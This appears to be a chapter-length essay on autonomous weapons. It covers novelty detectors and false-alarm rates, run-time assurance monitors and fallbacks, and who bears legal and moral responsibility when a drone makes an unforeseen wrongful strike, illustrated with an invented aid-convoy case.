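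The shuffled readings are encouraging because the detector caught the fault at once, even though the spacecraft had really recorded every value. The values no longer changed together as they should. Late readings are also normal values, but they still fit each other perfectly. They conflict only with what the spacecraft is doing now, and this small conflict was much harder to detect. So detectors can catch an abnormal combination of normal readings if it breaks a strong pattern that they measure.

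The last column shows a further problem with gradually exaggerated movement. The detector's scores were usually higher than they would have been without the fault, but they seldom crossed the alarm threshold until near the end. Mittag and colleagues set this detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-back normal data. A lower threshold would have produced earlier alarms but more false ones.

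They also found that one detector's scores rose towards the end of every flight, whether or not anything was wrong. The detector seemed excellent, with an AUROC of 0.901, when they compared late faulty readings with early normal ones, but its AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared readings from the same moment of the flight. An army buying a novelty detector would need to know which comparison the seller had made. All these figures come from one simulated spacecraft with only eight kinds of reading, so they are better evidence of which faults are hard to detect than of how often a real weapon would miss them.

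### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel situations and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary ones, which is considerably better than most of the results above. The rarer novel situations are, the less an operator should trust its alarms.

| Among 100,000 situations | 1 in 1,000 is novel | 1 in 10 is novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel situations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Real alarms | 95 | 9,500 |
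| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 67.9% |

When novelty is rare, the operator gets about 53 false alarms for each real one. After a few weeks, the operator could reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and a busy one will probably begin to dismiss alarms without looking. When one situation in ten is novel, about two alarms in three are real, and checking each one is clearly worth the time.

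James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in a 1995 experiment that most people responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. An operator who did the same would ignore 98% of the real alarms in the first case and about a third in the second. The alarms in the experiment were true at least a quarter of the time, so applying the result to the first case, where only 2% are true, is an extrapolation.

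The same operator may face both cases in one week. Because novel combinations cluster around attacks, the operator learns to distrust the detector on quiet days, shortly before its alarms become credible. Telling operators that an attack has begun, and that alarms are now more likely to be correct, should help.

A machine programmed to hold fire at every alarm will keep doing so however many are false, but the army would lose one ordinary opportunity to fire in 20. Engineers could also require two detectors to agree. If the detectors erred independently, they would jointly catch 90% of novel situations and raise false alarms in only 0.25% of ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are real in the first case would then rise from 2% to 27%. But Li and colleagues found that combining the confidence and distance methods did not consistently help, partly because both can fail on the same inputs.

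Benchmarks contain a larger share of unfamiliar inputs than a system would meet in service, so they make its alarms look more trustworthy than they would be. Mittag and colleagues compared equal numbers of normal and faulty readings. At that ratio, 95% of the invented detector's alarms would be real. If only one situation in 1,000 were novel, engineers would have to cut the detector's false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, without missing any more of the novel situations, for even half of its alarms to be real.

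### Run-time assurance, and the fighter that pulls itself up

Some engineers use *run-time assurance*, which doesn't depend on recognising unfamiliar inputs. A complex controller does the ordinary work while a much simpler program monitors a few measurable limits. If the system is about to cross one, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers have to prove that the monitor will act in time and that the backup works, but not that the complex controller is safe in every situation.

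The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft has almost run out of room and the pilot has not reacted, the system flies the recovery and then returns control. In 2016 a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. He survived because the system pulled the aircraft out of the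 dive. The same monitor could also take over from an autopilot.

Its central calculation is fairly simple. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, and can curve upwards with an acceleration of four times gravity. It then follows a circle with a radius of 250<sup>2</sup> / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres. Before it levels out it loses

1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) = 213 metres.

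The aircraft loses another 125 metres of height with each second of delay. The monitor therefore has to start the recovery while the aircraft is 213 metres above the ground, plus a margin for delay and for errors in the map. The same rule covers a fainting pilot, a distracted one and causes nobody has thought of, because the monitor doesn't need to establish why the aircraft is diving.

The developers also had to prevent false alarms, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. In a 2011 paper, Donald Swihart and colleagues ranked avoiding a collision third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

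### Why an unlawful target is harder to specify than the ground

No similar calculation identifies an unlawful target. A map of hills can stay accurate for years, but a lorry can stop being a lawful target within hours. Sensors can measure height above the ground, but they cannot record the intentions on which a person's protection can depend. Deciding whether an attack is disproportionate requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit of measurement.

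Nobody wants an F-16 to touch the ground except when landing, when its collision-avoidance system must not interfere. A weapon is meant to hit things, so a monitor would have to separate permitted strikes from forbidden ones, probably using the same sensor data that had already misled the main software. The aircraft also has a better fallback than a weapon does, since pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting a hill.

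A monitor on a weapon can still enforce limits on things it can measure, such as the time, the number of missiles fired and the availability of each safeguard. It could enforce the testing example's rule never to strike when both safeguards are unavailable. Over the convoy, it would have needed to detect only that the evidence against a strike could not have reached the drone, not that the vehicle was an aid truck. Like the ground rule, this rule works whatever makes the safeguards unavailable, including smoke, fog, a cracked lens or something nobody has listed.

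The monitor must not depend on what it checks. If it uses satellite navigation to keep the drone inside a boundary, an enemy who sends false satellite signals can mislead both the drone and the monitor. The monitor also does not help when the camera shows a mast clearly but the software misidentifies it, because every safeguard is still available.

### Holding fire, withdrawing, deactivating or asking

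A weapon that detects a problem needs a *fallback*, an action to take when it cannot continue safely. A car can often pull over, and Marron and colleagues suggest that a control centre should be able to force an autonomous machine to stand still. But a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, and a ship under attack may not survive if its gun stops firing.

| Fallback | Usually safe when | Can cost lives when | Event that removes it or makes it unsafe |
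|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The target can wait | The weapon is defending people | An attack already on its way |
| Withdraw | There is a clear route home | Friendly forces mistake it for an enemy | Lost navigation, or too little fuel |
| Deactivate | It is on the ground or over empty sea | It falls on people or stops defending them | People arriving below it |
| Ask an operator | The link works and there is time | The answer comes too late | Jamming, or many systems asking at once |

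Few accidents can prevent a weapon from holding fire, because doing so needs no radio link, navigation or extra fuel. The harm from holding fire varies enormously. The drone described earlier cannot check for an emblem and faces a 30% chance that the vehicle below is an aid truck. If four people are in the truck, striking would kill 1.2 aid workers on average. If a real radar left intact has a 2% chance of later helping to shoot down an aircraft with a crew of two, holding fire would lose 0.7 × 0.02 × 2, or about 0.03 lives on average.

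Suppose a ship's gun detects an object that has a 30% chance of being a missile that would kill 40 sailors, and is otherwise a civilian aircraft with four people on board. Holding fire would lead to 12 deaths on average, and firing to 2.8. Designers therefore cannot treat holding fire as the safe choice for every weapon. If the monitor on a defensive system shuts it down because the situation is unfamiliar, the people it protects may die. This comparison isn't a rule for firing, because a crew cannot legally settle its doubts simply by adding up expected deaths.

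Withdrawing gets a weapon away from people it might harm, but only if it can find its way. Jamming can therefore both alert the weapon to a problem and prevent it from withdrawing. The return journey can also be dangerous, as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was on its way back to base. A drone's own side might mistake it for an attacker if it returned early, on an unplanned route and without a working identification system.

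Deactivation suits a mine or a weapon on an empty beach, but a weapon that deactivates in the air will crash or explode. A drone that dropped from 1,000 metres would take at least 14 seconds to reach the ground, and could kill someone even if its warhead did not explode. A timer may also deactivate the drone when it happens to be passing over a village. Designers can reduce the danger by choosing crash sites in advance, but the drone must then be able to navigate to one.

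Asking an operator is the most attractive fallback in theory because it brings in human judgement. Marron and colleagues list questions that designers must settle first, including whom the machine should contact, what skills that person needs and what information to send. For the convoy, a useful message would include the fact that the camera was blocked, not just the word "radar".

Many weapons are autonomous because contact with a human operator is unreliable. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* says remote control is impossible in some cases, such as underwater operations and jamming. Even with a working link, operators may not have time to respond. Suppose 100 drones together assess 1,000 situations an hour, using a hypothetical detector with a 5% false alarm rate. They would raise up to 50 false alarms an hour, and at three minutes each, 50 alarms would take one operator two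 and a half hours to answer.

- On a quiet day, with one novel situation in 1,000, the drones ask about 51 questions an hour. That is roughly two and a half hours of work, so three operators can cope. Nearly all of it is false alarms.
- During an attack, with one in ten novel, they ask 140 questions an hour, or seven hours of work. Three operators can answer 60, and the queue grows by 80 questions every hour.

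Waymo's driverless taxis had a civilian version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once. Those cars could at least wait at the junction, although they blocked traffic. An army could keep seven operators on duty at all times, or limit the drones' requests to the most serious alarms. It would still have to decide what a drone does while it waits, so a drone that can request help always needs another fallback.

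Designers can arrange the radar-hunting drone's fallbacks in a sensible order. It holds fire immediately, contacts its operator if it has a link, flies home if it can navigate, and otherwise circles over open country until its fuel runs low and comes down there. Holding fire protects the convoy even if later steps fail. A ship's gun facing a missile has no equally safe first step, so its designers and commanders have to decide beforehand whether the gun should fire or wait when a contact at close range is unclear.

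## Who is responsible when nobody foresaw the situation

An autonomous air-defence gun may shoot down an airliner or let a missile through in circumstances that nobody considered. People will then ask who deserves blame, whom a court should punish and who should compensate the families. These can be different people. A company may owe compensation for an accident without deserving blame, and an officer may deserve blame for carelessness that is not a crime.

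In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a harder case, which he called the *responsibility gap*. If a machine adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, nobody can fully predict what it will do, and he argued that nobody can then fairly be held responsible for what it does.

### Why there may be nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) developed a similar idea into an argument against using such machines in war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks no one can fairly face one when the aircraft does it.

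- **The designers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and the buyer then takes on that risk. If the machine also learns from experience, its designers can no more answer for its later choices than parents can for their grown-up children's.
- **The commander** knew that something might go wrong. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the commander means punishing someone for another's decision.
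- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. A machine that could suffer as people do would have moral claims of its own, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore considers it unethical to use a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks having a person approve each strike would only postpone the problem, because armies will be under pressure to remove that person, who may in any case rely on a machine to identify the target.

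This argument does not apply well to the radar-hunting drone, because the drone has no reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose shells may miss, and that the commander who orders the shelling is responsible for the people they kill. By that standard, the commander who launched the drone is responsible for the harm to the aid convoy. Sparrow also accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical.

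In the convoy case, one engineer may have worked on navigation without satellites, another on reading emblems, and a third person may have planned the mission. Each may have done competent work, with nobody assigned to ask what would happen if both safeguards failed. That gap comes from how the organisation divided the work, and it can be closed by giving someone the task.

### Who sets the failure rate, and who has to meet it

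Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that nearly autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller reply that the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children they abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, like giving a learner the keys to a car and walking away.

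One way to assign responsibility for accidents uses an idea from engineering. A system's *tolerance level* is the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs, what it is for and who bears the risk. For example, a bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to 50 °C. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could have done more good elsewhere.

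A tolerance level can also be a rate. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. A single hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. The manufacturer knew that the drug would harm somebody and may owe the patient compensation, but it doesn't deserve blame for selling a drug that is worth having.

In the same way, public authorities would set a tolerance level for each weapon, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep to the stated conditions of use. Some wrongful deaths would still occur for which nobody deserved blame. Simpson and Müller think this is acceptable if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a flood-control dam, which may burst but still benefits the villagers if it makes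 them less likely to drown.

Critics can object that the army's own soldiers gain most, since they no longer risk their lives, while civilians on the other side bear the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller answer that an unequal reduction in risk is better than none, as long as the risk to civilians falls. They admit that whether it would fall is a "deep and difficult question".

That comparison needs to cover whole campaigns, because an army that no longer risks its crews may fly more missions. If crews make three wrongful strikes in 1,000 missions and drones make one, replacing 1,000 crewed missions with 5,000 drone missions would expose civilians to five wrongful strikes instead of three.

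In the convoy case, responsibility depends largely on how one reads the drone's specification. Suppose it required the drone to work in smoke and to work under jamming. A bridge that must carry 5 tons and withstand −20 °C must carry 5 tons at −20 °C. Read the same way, the specification required the drone to work in smoke and jamming together, and the engineers failed to meet it. If it covered each condition only separately, the blame shifts towards whoever approved a specification that left out the combination.

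If the specification instead allowed a certain rate of errors, such as one wrongful strike in 10,000 engagements, the convoy is like the hallucinating patient. Assuming that strikes are independent, a fleet that exactly met this standard would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful strike in 2,000 engagements, and less than a 2% chance of two or more. One wrongful strike is therefore weak evidence that somebody failed, and two would be much stronger evidence.

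### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a *moral gambit*, in which a person accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapon does, hoping that it will work as intended but knowing that it may not. This partly answers the objection that it is unfair to blame commanders for what they cannot control, because a commander who freely took on the risk has less reason to call the blame unfair.

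If the commander signs such an acceptance an hour before the drone takes off, the aid agency knows whom to ask for an explanation. But the commander's agreement means little if refusing would have meant disobeying an order, or if nobody had explained that the drone's safeguards depended on each other. Signing also doesn't make the commander guilty by itself, because a person can promise to take the blame for an event without having done anything wrong.

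Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that the gambit is acceptable only for non-lethal weapons, so their proposal would not make it acceptable to use a drone that destroys occupied vehicles.

### Foreseeable in kind

The drone's designers could expect several difficulties to coincide on some missions, even though nobody foresaw that jamming, smoke and an aid truck with a mast would coincide that afternoon. With the invented figures used earlier, at least three of the drone's 20 listed difficulties coincide on about 75 of every 1,000 missions. A fire insurer likewise sets money aside because it expects some houses to burn down, without knowing which ones.

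Harm is *foreseeable in kind* if people could have expected its general type, even if they could not have expected the particular chain of events. The House of Lords applied this idea in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The court held the Post Office liable because the lamp was, in Lord Reid's words, "a known source of danger", and burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

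Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal decided the other way. A cover had slipped into a bath of very hot liquid. People could have foreseen a splash. But a minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

The result therefore depends on how broadly one describes the kind of accident. Hardly any accident would be foreseeable if described in as much detail as "jamming, smoke and a mast", while every accident would be if described as "something goes wrong". A sensible description would have allowed people to identify which precaution to take. "The drone finds a target when neither safeguard is working" passes this test, because the precaution is to hold fire. "New objects that look like radars will appear" also passes, though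 the available precautions, such as updates and a check of the area before launch, are less certain to work.

People who can expect accidents of a certain kind have a duty to prepare for them. They should limit where and for how long they use the weapon, give it a fallback, and stop using it if accidents show that the precautions are inadequate. But expecting accidents doesn't mean that anybody wanted to kill aid workers. A construction firm that builds enough bridges knows that a worker will eventually die on one of them, but it doesn't intend that death. An accident doesn't prove carelessness either, because someone can take every reasonable precaution and still have an accident.

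### Intent and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and it separately protects vehicles on humanitarian missions. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

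The commander launched the drone to destroy a radar and was far from certain that it would hit anything else, so the ICC could not convict the commander of intentionally attacking the convoy.

Whoever plans a whole campaign can be virtually certain that civilians will die. If the drones will make 100,000 strikes and one in 10,000 goes wrong, the planner should expect ten wrongful strikes, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. That still isn't directing an attack against civilians, because the army aims every strike at a radar. But the Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Ten mistakes in 100,000 strikes would probably not be clearly excessive, though a much higher rate might be. Lawyers would then have to decide whether to judge the campaign as a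 whole or each launch separately.

Some courts have accepted less than intent. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, "wilfully" directing an attack at civilians is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" to cover someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but not "ordinary negligence or lack of foresight". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

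Suppose an officer had read that the drone could not recognise an aid truck in smoke and jamming, knew that both were likely and that a convoy was due, and launched it anyway. A court that followed the *Galić* judgment might find the officer reckless. The ICC probably could not convict, because the officer was aware only of a risk. An officer who never thought about the combination was at most negligent and would not be guilty under either standard.

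### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". If the crime requires intent to hit civilians, someone who honestly believed the target was a radar has a defence, even if a more careful person would not have believed it.

Two airstrikes in and near the Afghan city of Kunduz show how authorities have handled mistaken attacks when humans chose the targets. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an attack on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. It killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. German federal prosecutors closed the case the next year because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The US military attributed this to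 human error combined with failures of procedure and equipment. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital.

Human crews therefore already cause many wrongful deaths for which no one is convicted. Autonomous weapons could increase the number of such deaths, because the person who launches one knows less about the specific target and is more likely to make an honest mistake about it.

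Domestic law can punish some carelessness that international criminal law does not. Many countries punish negligent killing, and American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty. An officer who launched the drone in weather that its manual prohibited could face a court-martial even without intending harm.

### What a superior should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them. The commander must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish the crimes.

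The "should have known" test in this article applies only when somebody else has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime, and an operator's honest mistake is not one, so a general who never asked what happens when two safeguards fail is not liable under this article. The test would apply if operators deliberately sent drones after aid trucks and the general ignored the reports.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is wider in that it also covers breaches that are not crimes. Superiors can face "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for a subordinate's breach only if they knew, or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude", that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit it. An operator who keeps launching drones without the required checks could be committing such a breach.

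Reports of earlier accidents count as information about the risk of another. A commander who knows that a drone has mistaken a telephone mast for a radar cannot easily claim that a second such strike was a surprise. That knowledge would also count against the commander in a prosecution for recklessness, which doesn't require anyone else to have committed a crime.

### Designers and manufacturers

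Designers are rarely criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is liable as an accomplice only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who wanted the drone to hit radars had no such purpose. Victims are more likely to sue the manufacturer for damages.

In a negligence case, the claimants would have to show that the drone's engineers did less than careful engineers would have done. The engineers had listed jamming, smoke and aid trucks with masts among their 20 conditions, and at most 33 tests could have covered every combination of three. Unless they had another way to check such combinations, the engineers would find it hard to explain why they never tried this one. They would have a much better defence if the mast had come onto the market two years after the drone left the factory.

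Product liability law focuses on the product rather than its maker's conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm". A 2024 European Union directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove fault. But the manufacturer can escape liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

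This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the manufacturer cannot rely on its own failure to look. The convoy defect was discoverable. The new mast did not exist when the manufacturer sold the drone, but the directive also takes account of knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through software updates. A manufacturer that still updates the drone may therefore have to keep up with new masts.

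Military contractors have stronger defences. David Boyle, an American Marine, drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed into the sea and he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met.

- The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
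- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An autonomous weapon may not meet the condition that the government approved precise specifications. The government can approve the position of a hatch by looking at a drawing. But if it only requires software to recognise 99% of radars, it has not approved how the software responds to an aid truck in smoke, and a court might not count the requirement as precise.

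The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, so a manufacturer that never tested combinations has nothing to disclose. A manufacturer could also issue a blanket warning that "performance may degrade when adverse conditions combine". Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to the buyer when the manufacturer makes a limitation clear. This transfer is fair only if the warning is specific enough to act on, such as "do not rely on the emblem check when smoke blocks the camera".

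Foreign victims face a further obstacle. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, reasoning that in combat "no duty of reasonable care is owed to those against whom force is directed". It applied this rule even though the crew had fired at the airliner by mistake. The relatives of the aid workers would probably meet the same argument in an American court.

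### The state can be responsible when no individual is

A state can be responsible even if nobody is convicted. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out rules that courts largely treat as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is "attributable to the State" and breaches one of its international obligations. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A soldier launched the drone, so the state is responsible for what the drone did, even though nobody foresaw it.

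But the state is still responsible only if it breached a legal obligation. Attackers have to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilian, and an army that did so may have hit the convoy without breaking that rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can still violate the prohibition on attacking civilians. If it cannot, the state owes the families nothing. It may still choose to pay, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655 without admitting legal liability.

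If there was a breach, the state might plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses conduct due to "an irresistible force" or "an unforeseen event, beyond the control of the State", if this made it "materially impossible" to comply. A coincidence that nobody predicted might qualify, but not if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if "the State has assumed the risk of that situation occurring".

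A state that sends a weapon out of radio contact, knowing that it will sometimes meet unforeseen combinations of events, has arguably assumed that risk. But under the Commission's commentary, the assumption must be "unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the obligation is owed", and an internal launch order may not meet this high standard. States could remove the doubt with a treaty clause expressly accepting the risk that their weapons will behave in unforeseen ways.

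The plea would probably fail even without such a clause. According to the commentary, an unforeseen event must be "neither foreseen nor of an easily foreseeable kind", and coincidences among known difficulties are easily foreseeable in kind. The state could also have obeyed the law by leaving the drone on the ground. Force majeure is a better defence for a state whose disabled drone drifts over a neutral border in a storm.

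### The accountability paragraphs of the CCW text

Under the last part of the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law. To reduce unintended engagements, they should provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

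The draft makes people responsible for their decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a commander who made a reasonable decision must answer for an unforeseen result. An army that classifies the convoy incident as an accident rather than a possible violation might also conclude that the duty to investigate doesn't apply. The accountability part doesn't require anyone to compensate victims or keep records.

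The experts discussed a later version of these paragraphs in their last week of talks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Mozambique argued that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. Ukraine wanted the text to refer to accountability for the *use* of means and methods of warfare. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" and require only "effective mechanisms" of investigation, which would allow for outside investigators.

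Stop Killer Robots had commented on the earlier draft in March, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The campaign welcomed the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines, and argued that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. This argument is close to Sparrow's point about commanders. It is persuasive for blame and punishment but less so for compensation, since a state can pay for harm that it did not control.

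The chair told the United Nations committee preparing the November conference that the adopted report kept a set of measures on responsibility and accountability. But Human Rights Watch notes that the experts removed references to traceability and to the design and development of the weapons, which would have helped anyone investigating a designer's choices. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the final session that the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the report gives the families of the aid workers no new rights.

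### Should states pay without proof of fault?

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a way to compensate such families. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should answer for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war in general, including harm from lawful attacks.

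Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground, so a claimant does not have to show which engineer made a mistake. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

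Strict liability suits unforeseen events because it makes foresight irrelevant. The family of an aid worker would need to prove only that the drone caused the death. The state would also have a reason to look for dangerous combinations of events, even where no law or contract required it to.

One objection to making states liable only for autonomous weapons is that it could push armies towards weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose autonomous drones kill one civilian per 100 strikes, artillery kills three, and the state must pay $1 million for each death a drone causes. This would add an average of $10,000 to the cost of a drone strike and nothing to the cost of shelling. Crootof's wider proposal avoids this because it would also cover artillery, adding an average of $30,000 per strike.

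Critics also worry that a rich state would treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. That is a good reason to keep criminal law and the limits on use alongside compensation, but it doesn't justify leaving the families with nothing.

Claims would be hard to bring and to prove. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for crimes by its forces in the Second World War, because states are immune from such suits in each other's courts. A treaty would therefore have to create a claims commission. It would also have to cover cases where two armies were striking the same valley and only they know whose weapon hit a truck. The commission could presume that a state's weapon hit the truck if the state had one in the area and failed to produce its records.

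The largest obstacle is political, because some powerful states already oppose any binding rules, and these would be among the most expensive.

### What investigators would need to know

Investigators have to reconstruct what people knew before the strike and what the machine did during it, whether the question is blame, negligence or compensation.

| Record | What it could show about the convoy |
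|---|---|
| Design assumptions, including what each safeguard depends on | Whether anybody noticed that smoke disables both the emblem check and the backup for satellite navigation |
| Tests, and combinations that nobody tried | Whether the drone ever flew in smoke and jamming together |
| Known limits, and who received them | Whether the manufacturer warned the army, and whether the warning reached the commander |
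| The launch decision, with forecasts, convoy notices, area and duration | What the commander knew or could easily have found out |
| Sensor data, the condition of each sensor, software version and reason for the strike | Whether the drone missed a visible emblem or had no view of it |

The design records matter because an accident looks more predictable afterwards. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it more likely than those who had not. A tribunal that knows about the convoy will be inclined to think that everyone should have foreseen it. A dated list of what the designers considered, and why they dismissed some combinations, would help it judge more fairly. But the list could also incriminate the designers, so they may be tempted to keep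 it vague.

With the sensor data and the exact software version, investigators could replay the strike. They could change one condition at a time, such as removing the smoke or restoring satellite navigation, and see whether the software still classified the truck as a radar. If each change alone prevents the strike, the combination caused it. If neither change makes a difference, the drone may be bad at recognising aid trucks, a flaw the designers should have found in ordinary tests.

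Engineers usually call this ability to reconstruct a decision traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegation told the experts that the term generally refers to the system's history, the data that went into it and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Britain suggested referring only to explainability because the two are closely related. But an explanation that an army writes after the accident cannot replace data recorded at the time.

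A strike can destroy unsent data, so the drone could transmit a short summary whenever it has a link, or another aircraft could record the strike. If neither is possible, the commander should know before launch that nobody may ever be able to explain a mistake. That is a reason to choose another weapon if civilians may be nearby.

Armies can require such records when they buy a weapon. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notice on a meeting page from UNODA (2026) describes procurement as the phase in which buyers carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer has more influence over the manufacturer before signing the contract than after an accident, when the manufacturer's lawyers may advise it to release as little as possible.

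People will also say less to investigators who might prosecute them. Civil aviation therefore separates safety investigations from legal ones. Under the international rules for air accidents, a safety investigation is meant only to prevent further accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Armies could do the same, with one team to find the fault quickly enough to ground the other drones and another to decide whether anyone should face charges. The aid agency would have good reason to ask for outsiders on both teams, since the army would otherwise be investigating itself with records that only it holds.
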